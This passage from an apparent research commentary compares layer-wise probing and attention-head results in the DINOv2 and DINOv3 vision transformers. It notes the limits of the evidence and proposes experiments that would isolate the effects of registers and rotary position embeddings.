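Singal also reports two patterns that appear earlier in DINOv3 than in DINOv2. The probe's answer declines with distance along a clean exponential curve within the first quarter of the network in DINOv3, but only in the last third in DINOv2. The probe's trouble with two objects of the same class peaks at a relative depth of 0.26 in DINOv3, compared with 0.52 in DINOv2.

Singal calls this suggestive and rightly draws no causal conclusion. There are only four layers per model, and the fits at the intermediate layers are unreliable. The models also differ in several ways at once, since DINOv3 has rotary position embeddings (which build position into the queries and keys), register tokens and a different feedforward network.

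The single-head test shows no such contrast, since the best head is in the tenth layer of both Base models. The two results are compatible, because a layer where the decline follows a smooth curve needn't be the layer that best separates individuals. Sabri and colleagues also tested DINOv2 with registers. Its direct attention score was 0.791, compared with 0.795 without registers, and its best head was one layer later. Registers therefore make little difference to that test, though they could still affect the probe. Singal's measurement would show whether the contrast is real and whether registers contribute to it if it were run with offset-matched training pairs at all 24 layers of DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers and DINOv3. Separating the effect of rotary embeddings would require training two models that differ only in their position embeddings.
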